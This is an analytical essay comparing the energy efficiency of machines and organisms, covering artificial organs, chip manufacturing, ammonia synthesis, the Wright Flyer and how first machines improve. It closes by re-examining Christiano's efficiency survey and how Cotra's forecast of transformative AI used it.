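Heat and battery weight strictly limit how inefficient an implanted heart can be. One that used 100 times as much energy as a natural heart would draw 700 watts. It would release nearly nine times as much heat into the chest as the whole body produces at rest, and the batteries to run it for four hours would weigh more than 11 kilograms. The Jarvik-7 and dialysis machines could be that inefficient because the wasteful part stood outside the patient and ran from a wall socket. Dialysis can also work in sessions, since waste takes days to build up to a dangerous level.

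Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) also does the work of an organ, the lungs, by pumping blood through an external membrane that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide. Doctors normally use it for days or weeks, and it is hard on patients. Talapaneni and colleagues cite a study of 4,522 people on ECMO for cardiogenic shock in which 41% had major bleeding.

Energy use can't fully explain why some organs are missing from Christiano's list, however. The liver uses about 17 watts, so a machine 100 times less efficient would need 1,700 watts, about as much as an electric kettle, which a hospital would willingly supply to a patient whose liver had failed. Doctors already have machines that filter some of the toxins from such patients' blood, but none that makes the hundreds of proteins a liver makes. Christiano noted that many of the liver's functions are too poorly understood to copy.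 That is probably why the liver isn't on his list, so we can't infer much from its absence about how efficient an artificial one would be.

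## What can organisms still do that machines cannot?

As of 2026, organisms have five broad abilities that no machine can match: copying themselves from common materials, healing, building with molecular precision at low temperature, handling almost any object, and living at the size of an insect on whatever food is around. A liver, for example, can grow back after a surgeon removes more than half of it.

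### Copying, healing and building with molecules

One *Escherichia coli* bacterium can become two in about an hour when given sugar, ammonia and a few salts. *The minimum energy required to build a cell* (Ortega-Arzola, Higgins and Cockell, 2024) cites a count of 2.68 million proteins per cell, averaging 320 amino acids each. The bacterium therefore links nearly a quarter of a million amino acids a second, almost all in the right order.

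The RepRap, a 3D printer from the University of Bath, printed about half of its own parts in 2008, not counting nuts and bolts. People had to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the copy. In 2005 a Cornell robot made of four cubes built a copy of itself in two and a half minutes, but from finished cubes, each with its own motor and computer. Biologists have come closer to engineering something that copies itself. They chemically made the genome of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with about 500 genes, but they put it into a living cell, which supplied everything else. Industry as a whole copies itself, since factories make machines for other factories, but nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of factories could be.

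A broken arm usually heals in 6 to 12 weeks. An adult also breaks down and rebuilds around 300 grams of the body's roughly 11 kg of protein each day. Cells check new proteins for errors and refold or destroy faulty ones. *Life History Differences Between Lepidoptera Larvae and Blattodea Nymphs* counts the energy this takes as part of the energy used for growth. Engineers have made soft robots that close a cut when someone heats them to about 80 °C, and concrete containing bacteria that seal cracks around half a millimetre wide. Each of these materials repairs only one kind of damage, and neither can replace a worn bearing or a burnt-out transistor.

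The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, works at body temperature and uses four molecules of ATP for each amino acid it adds. It adds the wrong one perhaps once in several thousand links. Laboratory machines can link amino acids too, but if each step succeeds 99% of the time, only 4% of chains 320 links long come out complete. Biochemists who want a long protein usually put its gene into bacteria instead. Physicists at IBM positioned 35 single atoms in 1989, one at a time and at −269 °C. Chipmakers work much faster but less finely. The most advanced chips have wires 10 nanometres (about 40 atoms) wide, according to the Salata Institute's *Cutting the carbon footprint of future computer chips*.

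Estimates of the energy a cell needs to assemble itself from ready-made building blocks vary more than twentyfold. Ortega-Arzola and colleagues calculate a minimum of 331 joules per gram of dry *E. coli*, and compare it with other estimates of 847 to 7,438. The highest is based on the cell using about 25 ATP for each amino acid. According to *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, the bacterium would then need 96 ATP from each molecule of glucose, about three times what respiration can provide. At the more plausible 847 joules, assembly takes only about a twentieth of the energy the dry cell contains.

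### Hands

A human hand has about 17,000 touch fibres and, including the wrist, about 27 independent movements. Robot hands with 20 or more joints are on sale, so the number of joints no longer explains much of the difference between human and robot hands.

In 2019 a robot hand at OpenAI turned a Rubik's cube until it was solved, succeeding in 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 face turns and 20% when it needed 26. Robots do better when they work in a single setting with a gripper suited to the job. Amazon said in 2025 that its Vulcan robot could pick and stow about 75% of the items in its warehouses at roughly the speed of its workers. General household work is much harder for robots. In a 2025 contest of 50 simulated household jobs, the winning program scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished jobs.

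Christiano's survey compares a 20-kg industrial arm that lifts 5 kg with a 4-kg human arm that lifts 20 kg, so the human arm lifts 20 times as much for its weight. This overstates the human advantage, because the machine can hold its load at full stretch all day and return to the same point within about 0.1 millimetres, while few people could hold 20 kg at arm's length at all.

### Insect size and ambient food

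The smallest flying insects are wasps about 0.15 millimetres long. In 2025 engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, flew a 21-milligram rotor 9.4 millimetres across, but an external magnetic field powered it. RoBeetle, an 88-milligram crawling robot from 2020, carried its own methanol fuel and could walk for about two hours, but a person had to put the fuel in.

No insect-sized machine yet finds its own food, digests it and moves about. A few robots have used food for power. EcoBot-II, built in Bristol in 2004, used bacteria to turn dead flies into electricity and could run for about five days on eight of them. But it weighed around a kilogram, a million times as much as a fruit fly, and covered only about 10 centimetres an hour.

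### The energy needed to make a kilogram

Christiano's survey estimates that machines trail organisms by 2 to 4 more orders of magnitude in manufacturing energy than in running efficiency. It converts price to energy at 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per dollar, the method that overstated the energy used to make solar panels. The world economy uses only 1.5 to 2 kWh per dollar of output, so the method overstates the manufacturing energy of an average product about tenfold.

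Manufacturing data give a better comparison. Protein contains about 17 megajoules per kilogram and fat about 34, according to *A new flexible model for maintenance and feeding expenses*. An animal uses 1.92 to 2.38 megajoules to lay down each megajoule of protein and 1.17 to 1.37 to lay down each megajoule of fat, according to studies cited in *Growth in marine mammals*. Making a kilogram of lean tissue that is 20% protein and 5% fat therefore takes 8 to 10 megajoules of food.

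The chip figure comes from *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip* (Williams, Ayres and Heller, 2002), which traced the production of a 2-gram memory chip from quartz to finished package. Processing one square centimetre of silicon wafer took 1.5 kWh of electricity and 1 megajoule of fuel, and each chip needed 1.6 square centimetres. The total was about 41 megajoules per chip, including the wafer, chemicals and assembly, and counting electricity as the fuel burned to generate it.

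| One kilogram of | Energy to make it | Compared with tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Lean animal tissue | about 9 MJ | 1 |
| Passenger car | 50–90 MJ | 5–10 times |
| Packaged memory chips | 21,000 MJ | 2,300 times |
| The silicon inside those chips | about 215,000 MJ | 24,000 times |

The car's range assumes a weight of 1.3 tonnes and the 63 to 119 gigajoules that Williams and colleagues quote for making a car. Ordinary machinery is thus less than 1 OOM worse than tissue, while packaged chips are 3.4 OOM worse. The chip data are old, but the energy needed per area of chip has changed little. *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025) gives 361 kWh for an 8-inch wafer, or 1.15 kWh per square centimetre, and *ECO-CHIP* (2023) uses a range of 0.8 to 3.5 kWh per square centimetre.

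Growing animals also use energy to keep warm and move. A broiler chicken eats roughly 20 megajoules of feed for each kilogram it gains, and using that figure would cut the ratio for packaged chips to about 1,000.

Copper and epoxy, a chip's bulk materials, account for only 0.3% of the energy used over its life. About half of a chip factory's energy goes to heating, cooling and moving clean air. Refining silicon into a wafer takes 160 times as much energy as producing the raw silicon, and more than 90% of that silicon is lost in the process. Each chip also needed 32 litres of water and 72 grams of chemicals. Williams and colleagues call their total a lower bound because they had no data on purifying most of the chemicals.

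The engineer Farhang Shadman, whose research centre was partly funded by chipmakers, told Salon (2002) that weight is not a logical basis for comparing environmental impacts. He has a point, since chips aren't sold by weight. Christiano avoids the problem by comparing a brain with the twenty V100 processors that he thought would match its computing speed. At $3,000 each, these come to 1.2 million kWh, against 2 kWh for the brain, a gap of nearly 6 orders of magnitude. He lowers this to 5 in his text and gives 4 in his summary table.

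Even 4 seems too high, judging by carbon footprints. *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (2026) lists 130 kg of carbon dioxide for making one V100. The formula in Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, which adds up the processor, memory and other parts, gives 79 to 108 kg, depending on the card's memory. If all of this came from electricity at 400 to 700 grams per kWh, making one card took 110 to 330 kWh, compared with the 60,000 kWh implied by Christiano's method. Even that range may be too high, because electricity accounts for only 61% of the carbon from making a 7-nanometre chip, according to Zhang, Yang and Wang (2023), *Embodied Carbon Accounting through Spatial-Temporal Embodied Carbon Models*.

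Twenty cards therefore took 2,200 to 6,600 kWh to make, compared with about 3 kWh for a brain, using the tissue figures above. The gap is about 3 OOM, or 3.5 counting the fuel burned in power stations. Christiano estimates that the V100 is 1 to 2 OOM less efficient to run than the brain, so manufacturing adds another 1 to 2.5 OOM. His range of 2 to 4 extra OOM for manufacturing is somewhat high for processors and much too high for cars.

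### Fat and liquefied gas

Christiano also compared the liver, which turns sugar into fat, with equipment that turns electricity into methane and then liquefies it. The methane equipment costs about $800 per kilowatt. At his rate for converting dollars to energy, it must run for about 15,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to make. The liquefaction plant adds another 6,000 hours, and he rounds the total to 20,000.

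He guessed that a fifth of the liver's machinery makes fat and that this fifth can store 1,000 kilocalories a day. A whole liver's worth of such machinery would then store 5,000 kilocalories a day, and in 12 hours would repay the 2,500 it took to make. The equipment is therefore about 1,700 times worse than the liver's machinery, or just over 3 orders of magnitude, but he lists 2 in his summary table without explaining the difference.

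Correcting the figures shrinks the gap to between 65 and 90 times, just under 2 orders of magnitude. At 1.5 to 2 kWh per dollar, the equipment repays the energy used to build it in 1,500 to 2,000 hours. A 1.5-kg liver with the composition he assumed takes about 4,700 kilocalories to build, nearly twice his figure, so it needs about 23 hours. The gap still depends on what he called a wild guess about the liver's fat-making share.

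The gap in running efficiency is much smaller. Christiano puts the efficiency of converting electricity into chemical energy at about 40%, while the animal figures above imply 73 to 85% for storing energy as fat. The body also starts with sugar, which is already a fuel. Fat needs no refrigeration, whereas liquid methane has to stay at about −162 °C.

### Ammonia

Some bacteria use an enzyme called nitrogenase to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which plants need to grow, at ordinary temperature and pressure. Factories use less energy to make ammonia, but their Haber-Bosch process reacts nitrogen with hydrogen over an iron catalyst at 400 to 500 °C and 150 to 300 times atmospheric pressure. *Bio-Inspired Photocatalytic Nitrogen Fixation* puts the energy use of this process at 8 to 12 megawatt-hours per tonne, or 29 to 43 megajoules per kilogram.

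*Catalyst screening for electrochemical ammonia synthesis* rates nitrogenase as more efficient than Haber-Bosch, at 244 kilojoules per mole of ammonia against 520, but the 244 covers only the energy in eight molecules of ATP. Nitrogenase also uses electrons, which bacteria take from food. Making ammonia must take at least as much energy as burning it releases. Burning it releases about 19 megajoules per kilogram, and 244 kilojoules per mole comes to only 14 megajoules per kilogram.

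*The Conversion of Carbon Monoxide and Carbon Dioxide by Nitrogenases* gives the full recipe, which takes 16 ATP and 8 electrons to make two molecules of ammonia. A molecule of glucose can supply either about 30 ATP or 24 electrons, so the two ammonia molecules need

16/30 + 8/24 ≈ 0.87 molecules of glucose

Nitrogen-fixing bacteria need about 71 megajoules of glucose to make a kilogram of ammonia, counting 2.8 megajoules per mole of glucose. Legumes, which feed these bacteria in their roots, use more in practice, typically about 6 grams of carbon for each gram of nitrogen.

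| Process | Energy per kg of ammonia |
|---|---|
| Nitrogenase, ATP only | 14 MJ |
| Haber-Bosch | 29–43 MJ |
| Nitrogenase, ATP and electrons | about 71 MJ |
| Birkeland-Eyde process, for the same amount of nitrogen | 140–180 MJ |
| Legume roots | about 190 MJ |

Haber-Bosch uses about half as much energy as nitrogenase needs in theory and a fifth as much as legumes use. The Birkeland-Eyde process, which Norwegian engineers ran commercially from 1905, fixed nitrogen with an electric arc. *Mechanistic insights into the non-equilibrium thermodynamics of nitrogen fixation via acoustic cavitation* gives its energy use as 2.4 to 3.1 megajoules per mole, so even this early method used roughly as much energy as legumes do.

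Bacteria can still fix nitrogen at a much smaller scale than factories. A typical ammonia plant makes 1,500 to 2,000 tonnes a day, and a small one would lose a larger share of its heat. Bacteria still supply about 32% of the world's fixed nitrogen and factories 65%, according to *Investigating the Molybdenum Nitrogenase Mechanistic Cycle Using Spectroelectrochemistry*.

### Do the missing abilities have a common cause?

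One possible explanation is that all five abilities require making and maintaining a great many parts at once with few resources. Ammonia fits this explanation because it is a single product that a factory can make with a few large vessels. Copying and healing also fit, because a cell maintains thousands of kinds of protein and makes their replacements where they are needed.

Chips are a problem for this explanation. Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 billion transistors. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) uses Nvidia's own, incomplete estimate that making the card releases about 164 kg of carbon dioxide, which is about 2 micrograms per transistor. Engineers can therefore make tiny parts in enormous numbers with very low emissions per part, provided that the parts lie flat, come in a few repeated kinds and never need replacing. Chipmakers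 cope with faulty parts by building in spares or discarding the chip, but engineers have no way to make replacements inside a running machine from materials it can find.

That version of the explanation accounts for copying and healing, and for part of life at insect size. Digesting food takes many enzymes that wear out and need replacing. The short flights of small robots, though, are mostly due to their batteries.

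Much of what robot hands lack seems to be skill in using the joints and sensors they already have. Surgeons who operate through the da Vinci robot sew and cut tissue with small two-jawed instruments, most of which give them little or no sense of touch. Without a surgeon at the controls, the same instruments can do only a small part of that work. More joints and sensors would probably also help robot hands.

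## Why are first machines often inefficient, and how quickly do they improve?

Newcomen's engine used about twelve times as much energy as the horses it replaced, and the Wright Flyer used three to five times as much as a godwit. Their builders could accept this because they needed only enough coal or engine power for the machine to work at all.

### The threshold argument

A simple argument predicts that first machines will often be wasteful:

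1. A design works once the input available to it exceeds the input it needs.
2. The available input, such as engine power per kilogram, grows over time.
3. Inventors keep trying, mostly with designs far from the best possible.
4. So the first success tends to come when the supply has grown just enough for a poor design.

How inefficient the first machine is depends on how fast the supply of its input grows compared with how fast designs improve. Suppose the best possible design needs one unit of input and a crude one needs ten. If the supply grows by 10% a year, the crude design becomes workable 24 years after the best one would have, so inventors have 24 years to find something better. If the supply doubles every year, they have a little over three years, and the first machine that works will probably be crude.

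The argument compares a machine with the best possible design, but organisms can also fall far short of that design. Crops store only about 1% of the sunlight they receive, so a solar cell can waste most of the light it receives and still match them.

### How little power the Wright Flyer had to spare

For an aeroplane, the scarce input was engine power. In steady level flight,

P = W × V / (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)

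where P is the engine's power, W the aircraft's weight in newtons and V its speed through the air.

The Wrights calculated early in 1903 that they needed 90 pounds of thrust to fly at 24 miles per hour, according to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company's *1903 Wright Propellers*. They expected the machine to weigh 630 pounds, so they were counting on a lift-to-drag ratio of 7. Kochersberger, in *Reflections on the Wright Experience*, gives the same ratio for their 1902 glider. The Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company puts the efficiency of their propellers at 66%. For the machine they planned, the formula gives

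P = 2,800 × 10.7 / (7 × 0.66) ≈ 6,500 watts, or 8.7 horsepower

The Wright brothers had asked engine makers for an 8-horsepower engine weighing no more than 200 pounds, as Orville recalled (Wright, in *How We Made the First Flight*). They ended up building the engine themselves, and it gave about 12 horsepower. Once tests had shown that it would beat 8 horsepower, they felt free to build a heavier and sturdier aircraft (Wright, 1913).

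The Flyer weighed about 745 pounds with its pilot. A heavier aircraft has to fly faster to get enough lift from the same wings, so the power it needs grows with its weight raised to the power 1.5.

| | Weight | Speed through the air | Engine power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 630 lb | 24 mph | 8.7 hp |
| As built, wings at the same angle | 745 lb | 26 mph | 11.2 hp |
| As built, at the speed Orville reported | 745 lb | 31 mph | 13.4 hp |

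The Flyer's 12 horsepower was 8% more than the second row's estimate of the power it needed and 10% less than the third row's. It did fly, so the third row's estimate must be slightly too high. The lift-to-drag ratio may have been better than 7, because Kochersberger reports that flying close to the ground substantially increased the lift.

Another measurement makes the margin look larger. The brothers' propellers produced 132 pounds of thrust in a test, according to Wikipedia, and the finished aircraft needed about 106. But the machine was standing still during the test, and a propeller's thrust falls as the aircraft speeds up.

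The engine helped a little by giving extra power just after it started. Jarrett writes that it gave 16 horsepower at first and then settled at about 12. Kochersberger, who flew a replica in 2003, plotted the power it needed at weights of 750 and 760 pounds. He listed wind, along with the engine and propellers, among the things the Wrights still needed after 1902. If the lift-to-drag ratio had been half as good, the Flyer would have needed 22 horsepower and would not have taken off.

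### Engines before 1903

The engineer Octave Chanute, introducing the Wilbur Wright lecture printed as *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), said that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam motor, a marine engine, had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and a locomotive 200. At 60 pounds per horsepower, a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds, nearly as much as the whole Wright Flyer. Wright said in the lecture that several builders had made working motors weighing 9 pounds per horsepower, according to Hobbs's *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*. At that rate, a 12-horsepower engine would weigh only 108 pounds.

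Daniel Kokotajlo built a forecasting argument on this trend. He guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable for flight, and that aeroplanes therefore arrived soon after engines matched bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for historical engines. The resulting graph, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, shows engines improving steadily and flight arriving at about the time they matched bird muscle.

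The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, and most of the steam figures divide the power by the weight of an entire locomotive. The figure for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo argues that these problems don't change the overall picture, since even a twofold error in the bird figure would leave the graph much the same. A bigger weakness is that Kokotajlo already knew when aeroplanes first flew. He had his hunch before he saw the data, which partly offsets this, but a forecaster in 1890 would have had to choose power-to-weight ratio from many candidates without knowing when aeroplanes would fly.

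A slow aircraft like the Flyer needs an engine roughly as powerful for its weight as muscle. This is because the Flyer travelled at a similar speed to the godwit, and its engine, with water and oil, made up about a quarter of its weight, not very different from the share of flight muscle in many birds. A faster aeroplane needs an engine with more power for its weight, because the power needed for flight rises with speed.

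By Chanute's and Wilbur's figures, engines went from 60 to 9 pounds per horsepower in fifteen years, an improvement of about 13% a year. The Wrights asked engine makers for at most 25 pounds per horsepower, a level engines would have passed around 1893 on a steady trend. That date could easily be several years off, because it is interpolated between a steam engine and later motors of other kinds. But it suggests that light enough engines existed about a decade before anyone flew.

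### Aircraft that had the power and failed

Several inventors had enough power before the Wrights. Hiram Maxim, working in England, planned a steam-driven aircraft that would weigh 5,000 pounds and fly on 250 horsepower. Many parts were too weak, and replacing them with thicker ones added about 2,000 pounds. His engines gave 360 horsepower, but the machine also took much more power to drive through the air than he had expected, he writes in *Natural and Artificial Flight*. It weighed 8,000 pounds, according to Monash University's *Sir Hiram Maxim*. With a little over 2,000 pounds of thrust, a lift-to-drag ratio of 4 would have been enough for it to fly. In 1894 it left its track, flew about 200 feet and crashed, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity.

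Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, came even closer in 1903. His Aerodrome weighed 750 pounds with its pilot and had a 52-horsepower engine, according to the Linda Hall Library. It weighed almost exactly as much as the Flyer and had more than four times the power.

| Aircraft | Weight | Engine power | Power per kilogram of aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 8,000 lb | 360 hp | 74 W | short hop and crash |
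| Langley, 1903 | 750 lb | 52 hp | 114 W | two failed launches |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 745 lb | 12 hp | 27 W | four flights |

Langley's aircraft failed twice before it could use its power. On 7 October it snagged on the launching mechanism and fell into the Potomac, and on 8 December it collapsed in the air, according to Monash University. Langley had calculated that 24 horsepower would be enough. In 1914 other pilots flew the Aerodrome with an 80-horsepower engine, but none of them could turn it more than a few degrees, according to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, which is not a neutral source on Langley. Still, Clément Ader's steam aircraft had similar trouble in France. One skimmed the ground for fifty yards in 1890 but lacked adequate controls, and its larger successor crashed in 1897.

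Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, writes that light engines had practically solved the problem of power by the end of the nineteenth century, and that only the Wrights saw how much of the problem of control remained. The Flyer had little margin in control either. Culick shows that it was unstable, so the pilot had to correct it constantly, and that the brothers accepted this. The threshold argument therefore still works for flight, but it needs at least two thresholds. Engines had met the power threshold by the mid-1890s, and the Flyer was the first aircraft to meet the control threshold as well.

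Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but not the decade. That is compatible with this history if ten years counts as close. He also claims that better engines make the problem easier, because an engine 100 times as powerful for its weight would allow very simple designs. His example was a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor on each tip. In a later note on a copy of the Center on Long-Term Risk post, he concedes that this example was wrong, since a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft upright. Extra power would still have allowed heavier structures and simpler wings, but it would not have solved the problem of balance.

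The Flyer's thin margin was also partly the Wrights' choice. Langley's assistant Charles Manly had built an engine weighing 2.4 pounds per horsepower, which Google Arts & Culture describes as the best in the world until 1906. The Wrights' engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower with its fluids and accessories. Langley had a $51,000 grant, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome*, whereas the Wrights' bicycle business brought in at most $3,000 a year. Hobbs writes that Manly's engine took far more time and money than theirs. The Wrights stopped improving their engine when it was good enough, and a first machine can end up only just good enough to work for the same reason, even when better parts exist.

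### Cases that fit the argument badly

Newcomen's engine pumped water for well under half of what horses cost, because coal was so cheap at the pithead. Coal had been cheap there long before 1712, but the idea of a workable engine was missing. When the idea is the last thing to arrive, the first machine can beat the existing method by a wide margin.

Solar cells differ because buyers mainly want efficiency. Sunlight is already free, so cheaper fuel could not make an inefficient cell useful. Selenium cells produced current but were of little use for powering equipment. The first useful cell, made at Bell Labs in 1954, was roughly as efficient as the best plants. It came 71 years after Charles Fritts built the first solar cell.

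The power available to an implanted heart is limited, and that limit hardly changes. A device that runs on batteries a patient can carry must come within a small factor of the natural heart's efficiency to be useful at all. Nobody could therefore have sold a crude version and improved it later, except by leaving the wasteful part outside the patient, as with the Jarvik-7. By the threshold argument, we should expect such devices to succeed late and with fairly good designs, which may partly explain why some artificial organs are still missing.

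Walking robots have reversed the usual order by matching human energy efficiency first. The obstacle was balance. The electricity supply has always been large enough, so it cannot explain when the first success came.

### From matching the job to matching the efficiency

AI Impacts asked how long engineers take to find a more efficient design once they have matched an organism's performance. The earlier comparisons allow a rough answer for nine jobs. Most of the dates could shift by decades, depending on how one describes the job and which organism one picks. A negative number means that efficiency came first.

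| Job | Task parity | Efficiency parity | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running fast on flat ground | 2026, humanoid robots beat human records | 2003, Cornell biped, walking | −23 |
| Supplying power from sunlight | 1954, Bell Labs cell | 1953–54, against crops, then the best plants | about 0 |
| Fixing nitrogen | 1905, Birkeland-Eyde process | 1905, against legumes | about 0 |
| Pumping a patient's blood for months | 1982, Jarvik-7 | by 2007, a small assist pump | at most 25 |
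| Flying under power | 1903, Wright Flyer | 1940, P-51, against the godwit | 37 |
| Hearing very faint sounds | 1980s at the latest, laboratory microphones | not yet over the ear's full range | about 40 so far |
| Keeping patients alive without kidneys | 1960, long-term dialysis | not yet | 66 so far |
| Recording a detailed scene | 1840s, daguerreotypes | 1940s, television tubes, by share of light registered | about 100 |
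| Pumping out a mine | 1712, Newcomen's engine | 1840s, best Cornish engines, against horses | about 130 |

Choosing a different organism can change a row completely. The gap for flight is zero when the comparison is with an ordinary small bird, but up to 119 years when it is with an albatross. Comparing engines with working muscle instead of whole horses lengthens the gap in the last row to 185 years. The first row is the weakest because the biped and the record-breaking runners are different robots, and nobody has published the runners' energy use. The table omits ships and underwater vehicles because no good date exists for when they matched fish.

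The gaps were long for machines whose users had little reason to save fuel or light. Colliery owners burned coal that hardly anyone would buy, and a photographer could usually lengthen the exposure when a plate wasted light. Cornish mine owners, who had to bring coal in by sea, paid for most of the progress in steam. The builders of newer machines also had better science to work from. Carnot explained the limits of heat engines 112 years after Newcomen built his engine, while the builders of the first silicon cell already understood photons and electrons. The table has too few rows to separate these causes.

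### What the unfinished cases do to an average

The seven finished jobs took a mean of 38 years and a median of 25. Both figures are too low for all nine jobs, because the two unfinished ones have already taken 40 and 66 years.

Dropping unfinished cases biases the average towards quick successes, especially among recent machines. A machine that first matched an animal in 2000 can have a finished gap of at most 26 years by 2026. Slower machines of the same age have no finished gap yet, so the average would leave them out. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they count those patients as having survived at least until then.

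The same method gives a median of 37 years for all nine jobs, however long the two unfinished ones take, because both have already passed 37 years. The mean is at least 42 years now and will rise every year until both are finished.

No such correction can include jobs that machines still cannot do. Machines cannot yet follow a scent across a field, for example, so that job has no date for task parity and no waiting time, and nobody knows whether the first machine to do it will be efficient. The table includes only jobs that engineers found possible, and it favors those with reliable dates.

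### How fast machines improve

Several machines improved in efficiency at similar rates once they worked. From Newcomen's first engine to Diesel's, the share of fuel energy that engines turned into work rose about fortyfold in 185 years, or 2% a year. The energy aeroplanes used per unit of weight and distance fell to a third between the Flyer and the P-51, an improvement of 3% a year. The efficiency of silicon solar cells rose from 6% to 25% between 1954 and 1999, also about 3% a year. At these rates, a machine's efficiency doubles every 22 to 35 years, and a machine that starts a tenth as efficient as an organism takes about 75 to 115 years to match it.

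Machines can improve far faster in their first few years, when designers are removing obvious waste. Cornell's engineers cut the energy their Ranger robot used per unit of weight and distance almost sixfold in four and a half years. During early work on the 1903 engine, Orville Wright found that stronger valve springs raised its power to nearly 16 horsepower and roughly halved the petrol it burned per hour.

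Engineers mostly improve whatever limits the machine. According to Hobbs, the Wrights' engines gave about 12 horsepower in flight in 1903 and 28 to 42 horsepower in the models of 1908 to 1911, at almost the same weight. Fuel use per horsepower barely changed, from around 0.6 pounds of petrol per horsepower-hour in Orville's early figures to around 0.67, including oil, in published figures for a later six-cylinder model. The brothers needed more power to carry passengers and stay in the air longer, and Hobbs writes that they accepted whatever fuel consumption resulted.

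Cost has a better-studied pattern. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer unrelated to the brothers, proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−b)

If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of total production, the exponent b is 0.32. Production doubles more than six times over the first hundred units, which would bring the cost of the hundredth down to about 23% of the first unit's. Making another hundred after the first hundred thousand would barely lower the cost. This is one reason to expect rapid gains just after a first success.

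Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this rule on 62 technologies. They forecast later costs using only the data available at past dates, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate of six rules, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year. The two give nearly the same forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially, so each doubling takes about the same time.

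These results are about prices, which can fall without any gain in efficiency. Newcomen engines multiplied for decades, yet the average engine Smeaton surveyed in 1769 was perhaps no more efficient than the first. The database is also limited to technologies that survived long enough for someone to record their costs and output, so it probably makes progress look more dependable than it is for a new idea.

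Some inventions jump far ahead of the previous trend on some measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found ten jumps that clearly amounted to more than a century of earlier progress at once, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which Alcock and Brown made in a Vickers Vimy in 1919. The leap from selenium cells to a 6% efficient silicon solar cell within about a year looks similar, since selenium had hardly improved in seventy years. But the investigation searched for events that seemed abrupt, so its count gives little idea of how often a new machine will make such a jump.

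## Do these comparisons show that early transformative AI will be less efficient than the brain?

The comparisons are only weak evidence that early transformative AI will be less efficient than the brain. In her 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computation as a human brain, partly because Paul Christiano had found that machines are usually less efficient than organisms. Most of the gaps he found shrink when the figures are corrected, and they are gaps in energy use, which need not carry over to computation. Today's language models also seem to use less computation than a brain when they run at the speed a person reads.

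### Christiano's survey

Christiano, a technical adviser on Cotra's report, wrote his survey around 2018 as eight pages of informal notes. He looked for problems that both engineers and evolution had tried to solve, and compared how much energy or mass their solutions needed for the same performance. He concluded that human-made artifacts are typically 2 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOM) less efficient than their biological counterparts, and that the energy needed to make them adds another 2 to 4 OOM. He had expected a larger and less consistent gap.

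The table lists every row of his summary. The last column corrects his figures and in places uses machines newer than 2018.

| | What he compared | Gap in the survey (OOM) | Corrected gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | energy use | 3 worse | 1–1.4 worse per patient, 2–2.3 worse per litre cleaned |
| Artificial heart | energy use | 1–2 worse | about equal |
| Solar power | efficiency | 1 better | about 1 better |
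| Solar power | payback time | 4 worse | 2–2.6 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | payback time | 2 worse | just under 2 worse |
| V100 processor | FLOP per joule | 1–2 worse | not recalculated |
| V100 processor | energy to make it | 4 worse | 3–3.5 worse |
| Photodetector | performance for its power | 3–4 worse | 0–1.4 worse |
| Locomotion | energy use | 2 worse | 0–1.8 worse, for walking robots |

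Christiano acknowledged that converting a machine's price into manufacturing energy might bias the comparison in evolution's favor by up to a factor of ten. For an organ, he counted the energy in its fat and protein and thought that assembling them added 15 to 30%. He was fairly confident that the true figure was less than ten times his estimate, because predators reportedly recover about 10% of the energy their prey consumes.

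Even without corrections, the table doesn't quite match his headline of 2 to 3 OOM worse. The six rows on running efficiency average 1.75 OOM worse, using the middle of each range, and they are not very consistent, ranging from 1 OOM better to 3.5 OOM worse. After correction, the average is 0.5 to 0.7 OOM worse, or three to five times worse.

No calculation supports the locomotion row. Christiano's notes on movement are mostly a list of things he would like to look at, with a few facts about drones and robot arms. For example, the smallest drone he found was about 300 times as long as the smallest flying insect, but that compares size, not energy use.

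For computing, he compared a V100 chip, which he put at 50 trillion FLOP a second on 300 watts, with a brain that he assumed does 1,000 trillion on 20 watts. On these figures, the brain is 300 times as efficient, a gap of 2.5 OOM. He thought this overstated the gap by about 1 OOM, because the chip moves more data per FLOP than a simulated brain would probably need, it calculates with 16-bit numbers where 8 bits would probably be enough, and the brain might do only 100 trillion FLOP a second. His best guess was a gap of about 1.5 OOM.

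For this calculation, Christiano had to assume how many FLOP the brain performs, so the row compares the energy that chips and brains use per FLOP. It is not evidence of how many FLOP a machine needs to think as well as a person, which is what Cotra wanted to know.

### How Cotra used it

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, was interested in Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing speed because the hardware needed to train an AI system is related to the hardware needed to run it. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to train a general intelligence. There is no single obvious way to count the computation that "trained" the brain, so she used six hypotheses.

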